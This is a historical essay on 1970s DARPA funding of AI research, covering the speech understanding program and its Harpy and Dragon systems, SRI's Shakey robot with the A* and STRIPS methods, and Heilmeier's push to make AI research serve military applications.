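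Hearsay-II could in principle deal with less predictable speech. Its builders divided the work among separate programs, each with one kind of knowledge, such as syllables, words or syntax, which communicated through a shared data structure called a blackboard. One program might post a guess that a stretch of sound was a certain syllable, another might use the guess to propose a word, and a third might check whether the word fitted those around it. Each program started when something relevant to it appeared on the blackboard. Researchers could add or remove a program to see how much it contributed. This flexibility made Hearsay-II slower than Harpy, but it let the system consider sentences not written into a fixed network.

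### What the systems achieved

Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Harpy on September 8, 1976. BBN's system was called HWIM, for "Hear What I Mean", and the System Development Corporation and SRI built another together. The table compares the four systems with the target. The figures for Harpy and Hearsay-II come from Reddy, whose group built both.

| System | Builder | Misunderstood sentences (target: under 10%) | Computing per second of speech (target: about 300 million instructions) |
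|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Carnegie Mellon | 5% | about a tenth of the target |
| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | 16% with a simple grammar, 26% with a more complex one | 2 to 20 times as much as Harpy |
| HWIM | BBN | more than 10% | — |
| Joint system | System Development Corporation and SRI | more than 10% | — |

Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, accepted both male and female speakers, and answered requests for documents. The program's steering committee reported in its summary report, *Speech understanding systems* (1977), that Harpy was 91 percent accurate on sentences from five speakers. Reddy's figure of 95 percent is higher, probably because it allowed mistakes that did not change the meaning, while the committee counted any sentence with a wrong word as an error.

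Reddy's detailed figures do not support his statement that Hearsay-II was about as accurate as Harpy. Hearsay-II's best result missed the target, and his group had measured it on about 100 training sentences, which had been used to adjust the system. Results on new sentences would probably have been worse. In November 1975 an early version of Harpy, working on a different task, had understood 80 to 100 percent of its training sentences but only 25 to 48 percent of the test sentences.

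The other two systems are harder to assess. The National Research Council says nobody ever tested the joint system, but Wayne Lea, who visited the laboratories in 1977 to review the program under a government contract, reported that it had achieved some success. In *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions*, Lea thought that BBN and the System Development Corporation had missed 90 percent accuracy because they had aimed higher, trying to handle a sizeable part of spoken English and do longer-range research, which left them too little time to test and sufficiently restrict their systems. Lea had worked on the program as a contractor, so he was not a disinterested judge, but his explanation fits the difference in design between Harpy and the others.

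The target therefore favored the system that did the narrowest version of the job well. That result was reasonable for a demonstration but a less reliable guide to which approach deserved more money. Harpy's method, as Reddy acknowledged, needed a lot of memory and would not extend easily to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words, the size Roberts had originally wanted.

### Whether the program met its target

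Lea thought Harpy had substantially met the goals, and Reddy called the program one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget. Others, including some of DARPA's research managers, believed that the program had failed. They could disagree because, as the National Research Council explains, nobody had worked out the full details of the tests when the program began.

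The target's conditions were open to interpretation. The National Research Council describes it as requiring a limited number of speakers, while Reddy summarized it as "many speakers". Harpy's five speakers would satisfy the first version but barely satisfy the second. Harpy also used stored patterns for each speaker, and the target did not clearly specify how much advance tuning was allowed. In a separate test on strings of digits, Harpy got 2 percent of words wrong. The error rate was 7 percent when it used common patterns for 20 people, ten of them new to the system, and 11 percent over the telephone.

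The most prominent number in the target, 1,000 words, was a poor measure of difficulty. A better one is the branching factor, roughly the average number of words that could come next at any point in a sentence. Reddy presented figures for several tasks at the 1975 workshop. An IBM task with 250 words had a branching factor of about 7, because its grammar excluded most words at each step. A programming-language task with 37 words and no grammar had a factor of 37, which made it about five times harder by this measure despite its smaller vocabulary. The target did not specify how difficult the grammar had to be, so a contractor could meet the 1,000-word condition with an easy grammar or a hard one.

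A common test would have removed some of this uncertainty, and Donald Walker of SRI told the workshop that everyone had agreed on its value. Each team had hoped to try its system on two subjects, and in 1975 DARPA's program manager, Air Force Major David Carlstrom, tried to make the second subject the same for all. After a budget cut, which Walker put at 20 percent, BBN and the joint team each kept only one subject. Lea, however, gives the program's total cost as $15 million, the planned amount. He was still asking for a common test two years later. Without one, he wrote, it was impossible to say whether 50 percent accuracy on a difficult task was better than 95 percent on an easy one.

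The case that Harpy met the study group's written conditions is strong. The case for failure depends on matters the group left vague, on the other three systems, or on a hope that the program would produce something closer to a usable product.

### Pressure for military relevance

DARPA also changed what it wanted partway through. Carlstrom admitted to the workshop that the agency had given contractors "conflicting requirements" by telling them to choose more military subjects and also to find a common one. The System Development Corporation and SRI had built their system around a database of 265 American, Soviet and British warships. Carlstrom said such a subject was very important for selling the budget but probably not essential to good research, and he regretted the money spent on changing subjects.

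According to the National Research Council, the amendment and the mood in which Congress passed it encouraged some members to question AI research, including speech understanding and especially work on games such as chess. These questions were a political reason for caution. Hearsay-I's subject had been chess, but the sources do not show that the questions caused the change of subjects.

DARPA paid the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to study how the armed services might apply the program's results. One product was Turn (1974), *The Use of Speech for Man-Computer Communication*. But Bruno Beek, who worked on speech technology at an Air Force research center, told the workshop that he could find no application for the program's results and had no way to justify the work. Some of the reports had never reached the Pentagon's documentation center.

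Simpler machines already met the services' immediate needs. The Navy was using a commercial isolated-word recognizer in an experimental trainer for radar controllers, and it recognized 95 to 100 percent of the about 45 set phrases that controllers learn. The Federal Aviation Administration had found accuracy above 95 percent with a similar device. These users could have had a useful product within a year or two, but the program offered them research on a harder problem that they did not yet need to solve.

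The deadline made this harder to fix. Woods said the list of goals left the teams too few resources to develop possible spin-offs or run proper evaluations. Reddy expected that his group would not write detailed papers before 1977 because it would be too busy getting the systems to work. Some results from the specialist contractors never reached the systems, and Lea wrote that researchers left out other results in the final rush.

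A demonstration also hid much of the work. Carlstrom liked the idea of a "massive show and tell" because it forced each contractor to make all the parts work together. But his superiors saw a speech system as a single box, and he pointed out that a team with the best overall system might not have the best components. Anyone continuing the research needed to know which components were good, and could not learn that from one accuracy figure for the whole system.

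### The end of the program

DARPA ended the program in 1976 and did not fund the five-year continuation that Roberts had planned. At the original rate this would have been worth another $15 million. People who were involved, and later commentators, gave different reasons:

- Some DARPA managers said that the program had missed its objectives.
- Licklider said in 1988 that it had met its main objectives, but that this was not enough to save it because it had not produced a "conspicuously good demonstrable device". He thought speech understanding was somewhat ahead of its time, so DARPA had been right to stimulate the field but it was too early to push for a workable system.
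- The computer scientist Mark Stefik wrote in 1985 that some observers saw in the program's end a warning against setting short-term goals and milestones too early in an undeveloped field.
- Newell spoke of attempts by George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975, to cut back AI and speech recognition in particular, according to the abstract of Norberg (1991), *An Interview with Allen Newell*.

At the workshop in November 1975, ten months before the Harpy demonstration, Carlstrom said he did not expect DARPA to fund speech research at the same level in fiscal 1977. He said that budget was already "on the books", but thought fiscal 1978 might be better. The September 1976 results may have affected whether the agency reconsidered, but they cannot have caused the original reduction, which weakens the claim that a missed target ended the program.

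Success might not have helped much either, because a target with an end date gives a funder an easy reason to stop whether the researchers miss it or meet it. Donald Christy of the Naval Electronics Laboratory warned at the workshop that a convincing demonstration could backfire, because managers would ask why the researchers still needed research money instead of moving to a prototype.

The research lost its funding when the agency had less money for it, its potential users saw little they could use, and the director was skeptical. The reasons given for ending it included neither the 1969 law, which had expired, nor its milder replacement. The research could easily pass a test of potential military relevance.

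### What survived

Harpy's beam search became a standard technique, and other AI groups began to try Hearsay-II's blackboard design on image processing and similar problems. The most important legacy came from Dragon, an early step toward Harpy that was not one of the program's final systems.

James Baker and his wife Janet became interested in speech as graduate students at Rockefeller University in 1970. They moved to Carnegie Mellon because it had the computers and speech researchers they needed. While most of the field was trying to give machines knowledge of English and of what a speaker might want to say, the Bakers relied on statistics, such as the probability that one word would follow another. Dragon used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a sequence of unseen states, such as the sounds a person intends, each producing observable signals with certain probabilities. The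 system calculated which sequence best explained the recording. Mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses had developed the theory behind these models.

This approach was unusual at Carnegie Mellon. A later journalist wrote that Dragon had no grammar, expert knowledge or intelligence: "Nothing but numbers". The Bakers finished their doctorates in 1975 and joined IBM, where another group was also developing statistical methods for speech. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982, won the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986, and in 1997 released dictation software for continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The Speech Understanding Research program deserves part of the credit because it funded the environment in which Dragon developed. But IBM's parallel work suggests that statistical methods would probably have developed without the program, perhaps more slowly.

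Dragon's survival depended more on how Carnegie Mellon organized its work than on the target. At the 1975 workshop, Reddy reported that Dragon took 122 times as long as the speech it was processing. But the target assumed a much faster computer, and Reddy's figure of 14 to 50 million instructions for each second of speech was well within the target's limit, although the load grew with the size of the network. Accuracy was the bigger problem, since Dragon got about half its sentences wrong. Because the group was pursuing several systems at once and expected to discard most of them, it could keep Dragon's useful ideas. The other teams had one system each and fewer chances to learn from a failed design.

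### Agreed tests after 1984

DARPA returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984, as part of its Strategic Computing Program. Carnegie Mellon, BBN, SRI and MIT took part again, along with companies such as IBM and Dragon Systems. Because of the earlier dispute, managers and researchers agreed in advance on the evaluation methods and criteria.

DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, organized annual evaluations in which all groups worked on the same carefully designed tasks with the same test material. Groups without DARPA contracts also joined, including AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI. Everyone could see which method did best, and most groups soon adopted it. According to the National Research Council, successful techniques moved quickly into products, and some researchers praised DARPA for giving the commercial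 market a way to compare systems.

These evaluations corrected the main faults of the 1971 target. Researchers knew the test before they started, a single task made their results comparable, and repeated tests made a final demonstration less important. Funders could also track progress each year instead of waiting five years to judge the program.

The National Research Council also reports that quick adoption of the best current method may have reduced the range of approaches researchers tried, and that critics saw the tests as a sign that DARPA now cared less about basic research. A narrower range of approaches is plausible because an annual ranking compares methods as they currently perform. A new method often performs worse than an established one until people have spent years improving it, and a group that depends on its next score has little reason to wait.

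A yearly contest that counted speed could have made Dragon look like a dead end. In 1974 it was more accurate than Hearsay-I but far too slow to be practical on the computers of the time, and most AI researchers thought that its approach ignored the real problem. Yet by the 1990s the most effective commercial speech products used the statistical methods that Dragon had introduced to the program. Shared tests spread those methods quickly once they worked, but the people who first tried them needed funding that did not require a good score.

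## SRI's robot Shakey and the applied projects that replaced it

SRI began its speech work for ARPA a few months before the end of Shakey, its best-known AI project. Shakey was a mobile robot that planned its own actions, and ARPA funded it from 1966 to 1972. Nils Nilsson, one of its builders, counts it among the projects that ended because of the agency's turn toward applications.

### How SRI sold the robot

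In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (2010) recalls that he and his colleagues made many trips to the Pentagon to interest ARPA in a mobile robot. In April 1964 Charles Rosen's group sent the Pentagon's research directorate a proposal for "Research in Intelligent Automata", promising that the work would eventually lead to machines that could do tasks thought to require human intelligence. Ivan Sutherland, then head of IPTO, issued a work statement in November, but the contract did not start until March 17, 1966, almost two years after the proposal. So even before the amendment, a group outside the favored universities had to lobby hard for its first large contract.

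The project's first report, from 1966, described the goal as building an automaton able "to function independently in realistic environments". The researchers wanted it to solve incompletely specified problems and to improve with experience. This passage does not mention a military use. Nilsson (1984) reprinted it in *Shakey the Robot* with other excerpts from the project's reports.

The military purpose is clearer in the title SRI gave to reports of December 1967 and November 1969, "Application of Intelligent Automata to Reconnaissance". But under the ground rules of 1966, the researchers had put off much of what a scouting robot would need. They kept the hardware simple, gave the robot no arm, and decided against extensive research on visual pattern recognition so they could concentrate on the programs that would direct its actions.

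By 1971 SRI was calling its reports "Research and Applications – Artificial Intelligence". The word "reconnaissance" disappeared from the titles after the Mansfield Amendment, although one might expect the law to have encouraged military language. Titles are weak evidence, since ARPA argued for military relevance in separate statements.

### What Shakey could do

Shakey was a motorized cart with a television camera, a range finder and wire feelers that detected collisions. It got its name because it shook when it stopped. Controlled by a large computer over a radio link, Shakey moved among a few rooms with low walls, where it could push boxes and wedges. SRI made the rooms easy for a camera to interpret. Uniform lighting almost eliminated shadows, a dark baseboard separated the pale walls from the pale floor, and the objects had plain painted surfaces.

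The researchers finished a first complete system in 1969. In one experiment that year, Stephen Coles typed an English command telling Shakey to push a box off a platform. To reach the box, the robot had to work out that it needed a ramp, move one into place and drive up it.

Bertram Raphael, who had directed the work, explained in *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute* (1972) that the system's program executed its plans without checking the results, so the slightest error could make the whole system fail. He also reported that the team was spending more effort on fitting the programs into the computer's memory than on research.

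The team completed a second system in 1971, using a new computer with nearly five times as much memory. The system's programs formed a hierarchy. The lowest ran the motors, and those above them carried out actions such as pushing a box, and tried again if the box slipped. A planner chose the sequence of actions, and a supervising program compared the results with the plan. In one test, Shakey had to push a box in front of a doorway in a distant room, and the researchers placed an unexpected obstacle in its way. Shakey adapted its saved plan and took another route.

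The 1971 system still had severe limits. In one report, the researchers called the typical setting for such robots "a dull sort of place", where nothing changed unless the robot changed it. The robot could not accept a second task until it had finished the first. Its vision programs sometimes merged two walls into one or mistook a shadow for an obstacle.

### The A* search algorithm

A* (pronounced "A star") finds the shortest route between two points. SRI's researchers needed it because Shakey had to get around obstacles. Their program marked possible stopping points near the corners of each object, found which pairs had a clear, straight path between them, and then had to find the shortest route along those paths. Existing methods could do this reliably, but they did unnecessary computation on large problems.

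A* scores each point by adding the distance traveled to reach it to an estimate of the distance remaining. The program always continues from the point with the lowest score. For Shakey, the estimate was the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles.

Suppose that the robot can first go to point A or point F:

- A is 3 meters from the start and 9 meters from the goal in a straight line, so its score is 12.
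- F is 5 meters from the start and 5 meters from the goal, so its score is 10, and the program tries it first.
- An obstacle blocks the way from F to the goal. The only way on is through point K, which is 2 meters from F and 6 meters from the goal. K's score is 5 + 2 + 6 = 13.
- The program therefore returns to A. The path from A to the goal is clear, and the whole route is 12 meters long.

The program can now stop without exploring beyond K, because any route through K must be at least 13 meters long. This reasoning works as long as the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance, and a straight-line estimate never does. Nilsson suggested the straight-line estimate, Raphael added the distance already traveled, and Peter Hart recognized the general condition. The three published their proof in 1968, but the idea first appeared in the reconnaissance report of December 1967.

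### The STRIPS planner

STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, chose the order of Shakey's actions. It replaced a general theorem prover, a program that draws conclusions from logical statements. Raphael explained the theorem prover's weakness with the example of a robot at place A that must close an open window at place B. The program cannot make a plan unless someone gives it a rule that the window stays open while the robot moves. In a larger world it needs many such rules about what each action leaves unchanged, a difficulty AI researchers call the frame problem. The frame problem had limited Shakey to plans of two or three steps, because longer ones exhausted the computer's memory.

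Nilsson proposed the opposite convention, that everything stays the same unless the description of an action states otherwise. He and Richard Fikes, who had studied under Allen Newell, finished STRIPS around 1970. For Raphael's window problem, it would need two descriptions:

| Action | Must already be true | Facts to delete | Facts to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from A to B | robot is at A | robot is at A | robot is at B |
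| Close the window | robot is at B, window is open | window is open | window is closed |

STRIPS works backward from the goal. It looks for an action that adds "window is closed" and finds the second action. That action requires the robot to be at B, so STRIPS looks for an action that adds that fact and finds the first. The robot is already at A, so the finished plan is to go to B and then close the window. STRIPS could produce plans of about six actions in around two minutes.

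### When and why the money stopped

In February 1972, Raphael prepared a lecture on Shakey for a symposium in Tokyo. His group had just completed the second system, and he discussed problems for future versions and possible uses of robots in industry. He acknowledged ARPA's support under a contract whose number dates it to fiscal 1972, so ARPA was still paying for Shakey more than a year after Congress replaced Section 203 with the milder rule of October 1970.

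The Army Research Office in Durham, which had applied the 1969 law strictly to its own projects, monitored this contract for ARPA. But ARPA judged the military relevance of its own research, so the office's strictness probably did not affect SRI.

SRI's final report on Shakey, issued in December 1972, described several new ideas for planning and vision, which suggests that the researchers had hoped to continue.

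The explanations for Shakey's end come from later accounts. Nilsson, who was among those disappointed by the decision, wrote in 2010 that SRI had "grand plans" for Shakey but DARPA "demurred", and he blamed an emphasis on applications that began in the early 1970s. The National Research Council also wrote that the funder's expectations changed, exposing SRI's AI program to substantial criticism despite its achievements. The Council's account is not fully independent, because it relied partly on Nilsson's earlier writing about SRI.

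Nilsson does not mention the Mansfield Amendment when he explains why Shakey ended. The law may have made officials more cautious, but ARPA still renewed the project and only later decided to end it. That decision came about three years before George Heilmeier became DARPA's director in 1975, so the pressure for applications did not begin with him.

### A repair assistant instead of a robot

Nilsson and his colleagues looked for a way to continue their research on planning and vision while giving DARPA a military application, and chose equipment maintenance, repair and training. In the *Consulting Systems* chapter of his history, Nilsson (2009) quotes their argument that the need "cannot be satisfied merely by writing more and better manuals". They told the agency that anything that reduced the cost of repairs and the demand for scarce experts would be extremely important to the armed forces.

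The project, called the computer-based consultant, was meant to advise an apprentice on how to take apart and reassemble a small air compressor. The apprentice would ask for help aloud, with a small vocabulary, and the computer would answer in a synthetic voice. A camera would help it follow the work and identify the part the apprentice was pointing to. A planning program would determine what the apprentice should do next.

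SRI probably shifted its focus to the consultant quickly. *Artificial Intelligence*, a progress report by Hart, Fikes and colleagues (1972), described the consultant as the specific focus of their research. SRI's catalog dates the report to 1972, but the abstract may belong to a later report in the series.

According to Nilsson, the new project had "obvious military relevance". Every armed service repairs equipment, so an official could explain the connection in one step, as the strict 1969 law had seemed to require. Explaining the military relevance of Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes around an office, took several steps.

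The consultant was nearly as ambitious technically as Shakey, since it combined speech, vision and planning. Nilsson called it "pretty much a continuation" of Shakey, with a person carrying out the plan in place of the robot. SRI did more than describe the same work in military terms, though, because the researchers kept most of their questions but gave up the robot they had used to study them together.

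### What happened to the people and their research

Hart, Fikes and Nilsson all stayed to work on the new program, and by 1984 Nilsson was director of SRI's AI center. In *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition of the SRI Artificial Intelligence Center*, Nilsson (1984) wrote that the center had endured 25 years of "boom and bust in fashion" and "graduated" more than a hundred AI researchers. ARPA was also paying SRI for speech research by early 1972, so the center did not depend on the robot alone. It is unclear whether the center's total funding rose or fell.

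Research on planning continued without the robot. Earl Sacerdoti, a Stanford graduate student at SRI, had hoped to give Shakey hierarchical planning, which settles the main steps before the details. A commuter, for example, decides whether to drive or take the subway before thinking about car keys. Sacerdoti's first program, ABSTRIPS, ran STRIPS repeatedly, considering more of the detailed conditions each time. His second, NOAH, which he described in 1975, could also leave the order of steps open until the details determined which should come first.

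Austin Tate and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh built a similar planner, NONLIN, in 1975 and 1976. Britain's Science Research Council, which had published James Lighthill's critical report on AI in 1973, funded the work. Later planners at SRI and Edinburgh built on both programs.

### Whether Shakey failed

Shakey failed as a military product. The Computer History Museum, which exhibits the robot, describes it as "not a practical tool". Nilsson conceded that practical robots of this kind would need much more research and much better computers. Even in 1979, the Stanford Cart, a camera-guided vehicle at Stanford's AI laboratory, crossed a cluttered room without help but took about five hours to travel 20 meters, so a new version of Shakey in the mid-1970s would probably not have been close to military use either.

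Shakey partly met the goals of 1966, which are a fairer standard. It solved problems that required it to work out intermediate steps, and it could save a plan in general form and reuse it, a simple kind of learning. It worked in a physical environment, though hardly a realistic one. The researchers described their progress in vision as a "very small" first step toward a general visual ability.

The Shakey project's greatest success was the methods it produced. The chief technical officer of a vehicle navigation company wrote to Hart in 2002 that his firm, like most of its industry, used a variant of A* to compute routes. A games consultant told Nilsson in 2003 that A* was by far the most widely used method for finding paths in computer games. Many planning programs still describe an action as STRIPS did, by the facts it requires, deletes and adds.

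Supporters also credit Shakey with the layered software design of later robots. Robohub's *Shakey is first robot to receive IEEE Milestone award* gives the example of Stanley, the self-driving car that won a DARPA race in 2005. This claim comes from the case for an award, and engineers might have developed layered software without Shakey's example. DARPA declined to continue the project in 1972 but now presents it as an achievement. The agency's web page *Shakey the Robot* calls Shakey the first mobile robot with enough AI to find its own way through a set of rooms.

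In 1972, program managers could not have known that A* would one day guide cars. SRI had already produced both A* and STRIPS, though, and reviewers could have given it credit for them if they had counted new methods. If they had looked for a military application instead, they would have found only a slow robot in a set of specially painted rooms.

SRI had finished both methods by about 1970, so the field kept them when the project ended, but it lost the work on a complete robot that would have followed. Raphael thought building the 1969 system had been worthwhile mainly because it exposed problems that researchers working on separate parts had overlooked, such as how to check whether a plan was succeeding. The consultant could also expose some of these problems, but a person did the physical work and much of the recovery from mistakes.

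## George Heilmeier's demands of 1975 and the university laboratories

SRI had already dropped its robot project to work on a repair assistant when George Heilmeier became DARPA's director around the start of 1975. The university laboratories had kept more of their freedom. Heilmeier told IPTO to turn most of its AI research toward problems the armed forces wanted solved. He also expected researchers to explain in plain words what they were doing, how long it would take and how anyone could check the result. Stanford's case is the easiest to follow because its AI laboratory stored proposals, drafts and network mail from those years on its computer.

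### Questions before Heilmeier

DARPA had begun to press AI researchers before 1975. Feigenbaum told Aspray that in 1970 or 1971 the director, Stephen Lukasik, started asking what AI had done for him lately. Feigenbaum and Steve Crocker, the program manager for AI, answered with a thick document that included contributions from many researchers. Feigenbaum thought that his own program, DENDRAL, had persuaded Lukasik because it matched people with doctorates at analyzing chemical data, though he admitted that other laboratories would tell the story differently. In about 1972 Lukasik spoke to a meeting of DARPA-funded researchers. He drew a curve for a normal project, which fell to zero after five years, and then a horizontal line for AI, which he called his long-term investment.

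The laboratories also had to show military relevance. Feigenbaum recalled that what he and his colleagues knew about the military "could be put in a thimble", and that the paragraphs they wrote about it were silly. DARPA's staff agreed and attached their own wording to the proposals before these reached the director's office, without the researchers seeing it. Students later obtained some of these texts under the Freedom of Information Act and confronted McCarthy with military purposes he had never heard of.

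Feigenbaum's recollection is useful, although it came almost twenty years later, because GAO's 1970 audit did not cover the relevance statements for AI. The arrangement protected the research from interference, but a statement the researcher had never read could not guide the work or give any military office a reason to expect anything from it.

### What Stanford promised in 1973

In January 1973 Stanford asked DARPA for $3 million over two years and two weeks, starting in mid-June. *Proposal to the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (McCarthy, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1973) divided the request as follows.

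| Project | Head | Requested per year |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence: robotics, representation of knowledge, proofs about programs, automatic deduction | John McCarthy | $1.25 million |
| Heuristic programming: programs that assist scientists, including DENDRAL | Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg | $200,000 |
| Rules for communication between networked computers | Vinton Cerf | about $50,000 |

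In his part, McCarthy wrote that the AI problem would remain unsolved because decisive results in such a subject come slowly "and require genius". His laboratory would understand more mechanisms of intelligence and make machines carry them out, but "the precise results cannot be predicted". For the short term he offered three definite results. The laboratory would do groundwork for automatic assembly and inspection in factories, check proofs that simple compilers (programs that translate other programs into machine language) worked correctly, and represent in a computer everything needed to solve what he called the travel problem.

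The travel problem was to plan a journey to a foreign city. A program would need general facts about cars and airplanes, information on where to find an airline schedule, and facts about other people, such as that a ticket agent hands over a ticket in exchange for money. It would also have to recognize what it could safely leave until later, such as the gate for a connecting flight. McCarthy proposed a test for success in which a proof-checking program, given a plan for the trip, should be able to confirm that the plan would work, barring accidents, strikes "and other acts of God or government".

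The laboratory made respectable progress on the first two promises. Its robot arm could already assemble an automobile water pump from parts in known places, and McCarthy (1974), in *1973 ARPA Project Summary*, reported that the group had since done it with touch, force sensing and vision. A year later McCarthy (1975), in *1974 ARPA Project Summary*, described a set of formal rules for the programming language Pascal as a major step toward practical checking of programs. However, the summary at the front of the 1973 proposal mentioned industry, chemistry and climate but no military use.

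### Milestones for Stanford

Licklider returned to run IPTO in January 1974, after Roberts had left for a company that sold network services. He found much less room to start new projects. According to *Creating the Needed Interface*, a Telepolis article on the history of the office that quotes several participants, Licklider said that Lukasik had "a fixed idea" that a proposal without milestones was not a proposal, and believed that more milestones made a better one. Stanford had to completely restructure a proposal that Licklider considered excellent for its ideas and add milestones to it, which embarrassed everyone concerned.

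Licklider placed this episode in his second term, so it probably concerned a later proposal than the one of January 1973. Either way, the demand for milestones came before Heilmeier, from Lukasik, a director who had publicly called AI a long-term investment.

Telepolis quotes Les Earnest, who handled much of the Stanford laboratory's administration, as objecting that "there's no way to schedule discoveries." Licklider had written milestones into proposals in the 1960s, but they had few consequences until a director began reading them in the 1970s.

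### Why Heilmeier wanted something different

Heilmeier was a device physicist who had helped invent the liquid crystal display at the electronics company RCA. He came to the Pentagon as a White House Fellow and then worked for John Foster, the research director who had defended the department's basic research against Mansfield in 1969. As Foster's assistant director for electronics, physical sciences and computers, he heard complaints from the offices that were supposed to benefit from IPTO's work.

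In an interview for DARPA (2007), Heilmeier said that some directors had stopped reading the DARPA orders they signed, which were the last documents before money went out. He read every one, wrote comments and went to find the person responsible if they disagreed. He also thought that a few universities felt entitled to support. One visitor told him that his job was to get the money to the researchers, not to ask them to account for results. Heilmeier replied that DARPA funded ideas and did not care whether they came from a famous institute or "Succotash College".

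About four months after he started, Heilmeier spent an afternoon telling the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, about six "silver bullets" on which DARPA would concentrate. Each had to give the military a new capability, about ten times the performance at the same price, or the same capability at a lower price. The ones he recalled were an airplane that radar could hardly detect, long-range detection of quiet submarines, lasers in space, command systems that adapted to the commander, and vehicles that predicted their own breakdowns. The first two are easy to justify, because surface-to-air missiles and Soviet submarines were then the Pentagon's two largest technical worries.

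AI was not on this list as a field. Heilmeier thought that some AI research was fine work and some would take a very long time, and that the field could contribute to national security but was not doing so. He recalled telling the researchers that they expected money without proposals and wrote no reports that let him judge their progress. That was unfair to Stanford, whose 1973 proposal ran to more than a hundred pages and whose laboratory sent IPTO yearly summaries. He could more fairly have complained that a reader outside the field could not tell from these documents how much progress the money had bought.

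Heilmeier also had a practical reason for wanting examples. Some members of Congress preferred to move research money to underfunded weapons, and he had to fight for his budget. If AI groups solved a couple of military problems, he could tell Congress that the research was useful. His two favorite problems were Morse code and sonar. A computer might learn to read Morse code and identify the operator by his "fist", the personal rhythm of his keying. It might also learn to recognize a submarine from paper tracings of sound picked up by underwater microphones, as a few experienced Navy men could.

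### Licklider's Easter message

Licklider began a long network message on Easter Sunday 1975 and sent it on Wednesday, April 2, to thirteen people at IPTO-funded laboratories, including McCarthy, Feigenbaum and Nilsson. McCarthy's stored copy lacks the sender's name, but the message is signed "Lick", another copy names Licklider as the sender, and Telepolis quotes it as his.

He wrote that DARPA's leaders increasingly devalued basic research. He strongly favored helping the Defense Department with its pressing problems, but he expected the help to come from new methods. The agency was instead moving toward research inside specific military problems, with no place for work that "does not have a military 'buyer' ready to take it over". Heilmeier was pressing him to redirect the university AI groups. Heilmeier had criticized the speech program and a planned program on interpreting images because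 no service was ready to adopt the results. He also judged IPTO's programs by asking Pentagon offices what they thought of them.

Licklider put DARPA's spending on basic AI research at more than $50 million over more than ten years. He conceded that it was natural for a director to ask what national defense had gained, and most people who heard the question answered "I don't know" or even "nothing". IPTO pointed to time-sharing, programming techniques that had come out of AI work, and expert programs such as DENDRAL, but administrators were looking for intelligent weapons. Licklider thought the two sides started from different premises. He took it as an axiom that machines able to understand language and interpret satellite photographs would matter enormously to the military, while Heilmeier's basic question was who in the department needed the work and would help pay for it now.

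An outline for an AI research plan, apparently from IPTO in the same spring, shows how the office tried to answer. It attributes time-sharing, several standard ways of storing and finding data, and MACSYMA, an MIT program that did algebra and calculus for users at the Naval Research Laboratory and NASA, mainly or in large part to AI. It also lists seven institutions, including General Motors, that used a robot arm designed at Stanford. AI deserved much of this credit, but the techniques had become ordinary programming, so few people in the Pentagon would have connected them with AI.

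On Monday Licklider and Dave Russell, his colleague at IPTO, spent an hour and a half with Heilmeier and came away with definite instructions:

- DARPA would stop funding AI as an open-ended stream of research.
- Most of the AI work it paid for should test whether the field could already serve real defense needs.
- NSF or some other agency should take over basic AI research, or at least pay a fairer share.
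- IPTO's AI budget would not fall for the time being, but the same money now had to cover the applied work too.

Licklider and Russell were to look for other agencies willing to pay, and some contracts would receive short extensions, perhaps six months, during the redirection. Heilmeier wanted to avoid damaging the field, but he would set the allocations himself if the shift went too slowly.

The third instruction was close to what Mansfield had wanted in 1969, but Licklider's message does not mention the Mansfield Amendment or the milder law that replaced it. He blames the director, Pentagon critics, his own office's poor connections with the services, and officials who opposed any work that would not be finished before they left their jobs. He brings up Congress because it might cut the budget and because one committee staff member disliked research on automatic programming. His job was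 to defend AI against relevance demands, and he was writing privately to allies, so he would have had good reason to name the law if he had thought it important.

Licklider also conceded that IPTO "is (and always has been) weak" in its links to the Defense Department, and that basic computer science could not get by if it stayed as inward-looking as it probably was. He proposed that IPTO embrace applications and bring in industrial companies and military laboratories as an engineering wing. The universities would gain users and a better test of their ideas, he argued, and each success would justify more money for both basic and applied work, though he admitted that at first this would have to be done on a level or shrinking budget. He was planning to return to MIT in September and feared that his departure would let Heilmeier appoint someone strongly committed to applications.

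### The catechism

Heilmeier and his staff settled on a standard set of questions for any project, which they called "the Catechism". In his 2007 account they were, without jargon:

1. What are you trying to do?
2. How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice?
3. What is really new in your approach, and why do you think it can succeed?
4. If you succeed beyond your wildest dreams, what difference will it make to national security?
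5. What are the risks, and do you have a plan to reduce them?
6. How long will it take?
7. How much will it cost?
8. What are the midterm and final exams?

Heilmeier said he did not remember how many projects had survived the questions, and that a better measure would be how many had changed because of the discussion.

### Formal reasoning under the questions

Stanford's work on formal reasoning is a hard test of Heilmeier's demands. *Formal Reasoning* (McCarthy, Weyhrauch, Glassmire and colleagues, 1975), a draft dated August 10, describes it as perhaps the laboratory's major effort on the theoretical side of AI. The draft covers the next eighteen months and combines three earlier lines of work.

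The first question is easy to answer. The group wanted a program that could check whether a chain of reasoning was correct, first in mathematics, then about computer programs, and eventually about everyday life. McCarthy had argued since 1959 that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. Checking an argument is easier than inventing one, so the group could study how a computer should represent facts before anyone knew how to make it find solutions.

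The draft also answers the second question well. Existing programs reasoned cleverly about one subject at a time, but what researchers wrote for one subject rarely helped with another. General theorem provers could not express some common kinds of mathematical statement, so they could not handle much of arithmetic and set theory.

The group had a specific new idea, called semantic attachment. The group's program, FOL, worked in first-order logic, a formal language for stating facts about objects and drawing conclusions by fixed rules. In pure logic, a program would have to prove from the position of every piece that the Black king in a chess problem is in check, whereas a person just looks at the board. Semantic attachment let FOL do something similar to looking by connecting a term in the logic to a small program that computed the answer directly. The same chess problem also needed deduction,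 for example to show that a certain White rook must once have been a pawn. By combining the two, the group hoped to learn how observation and reasoning fit together, and later to replace the chessboard with a television camera.

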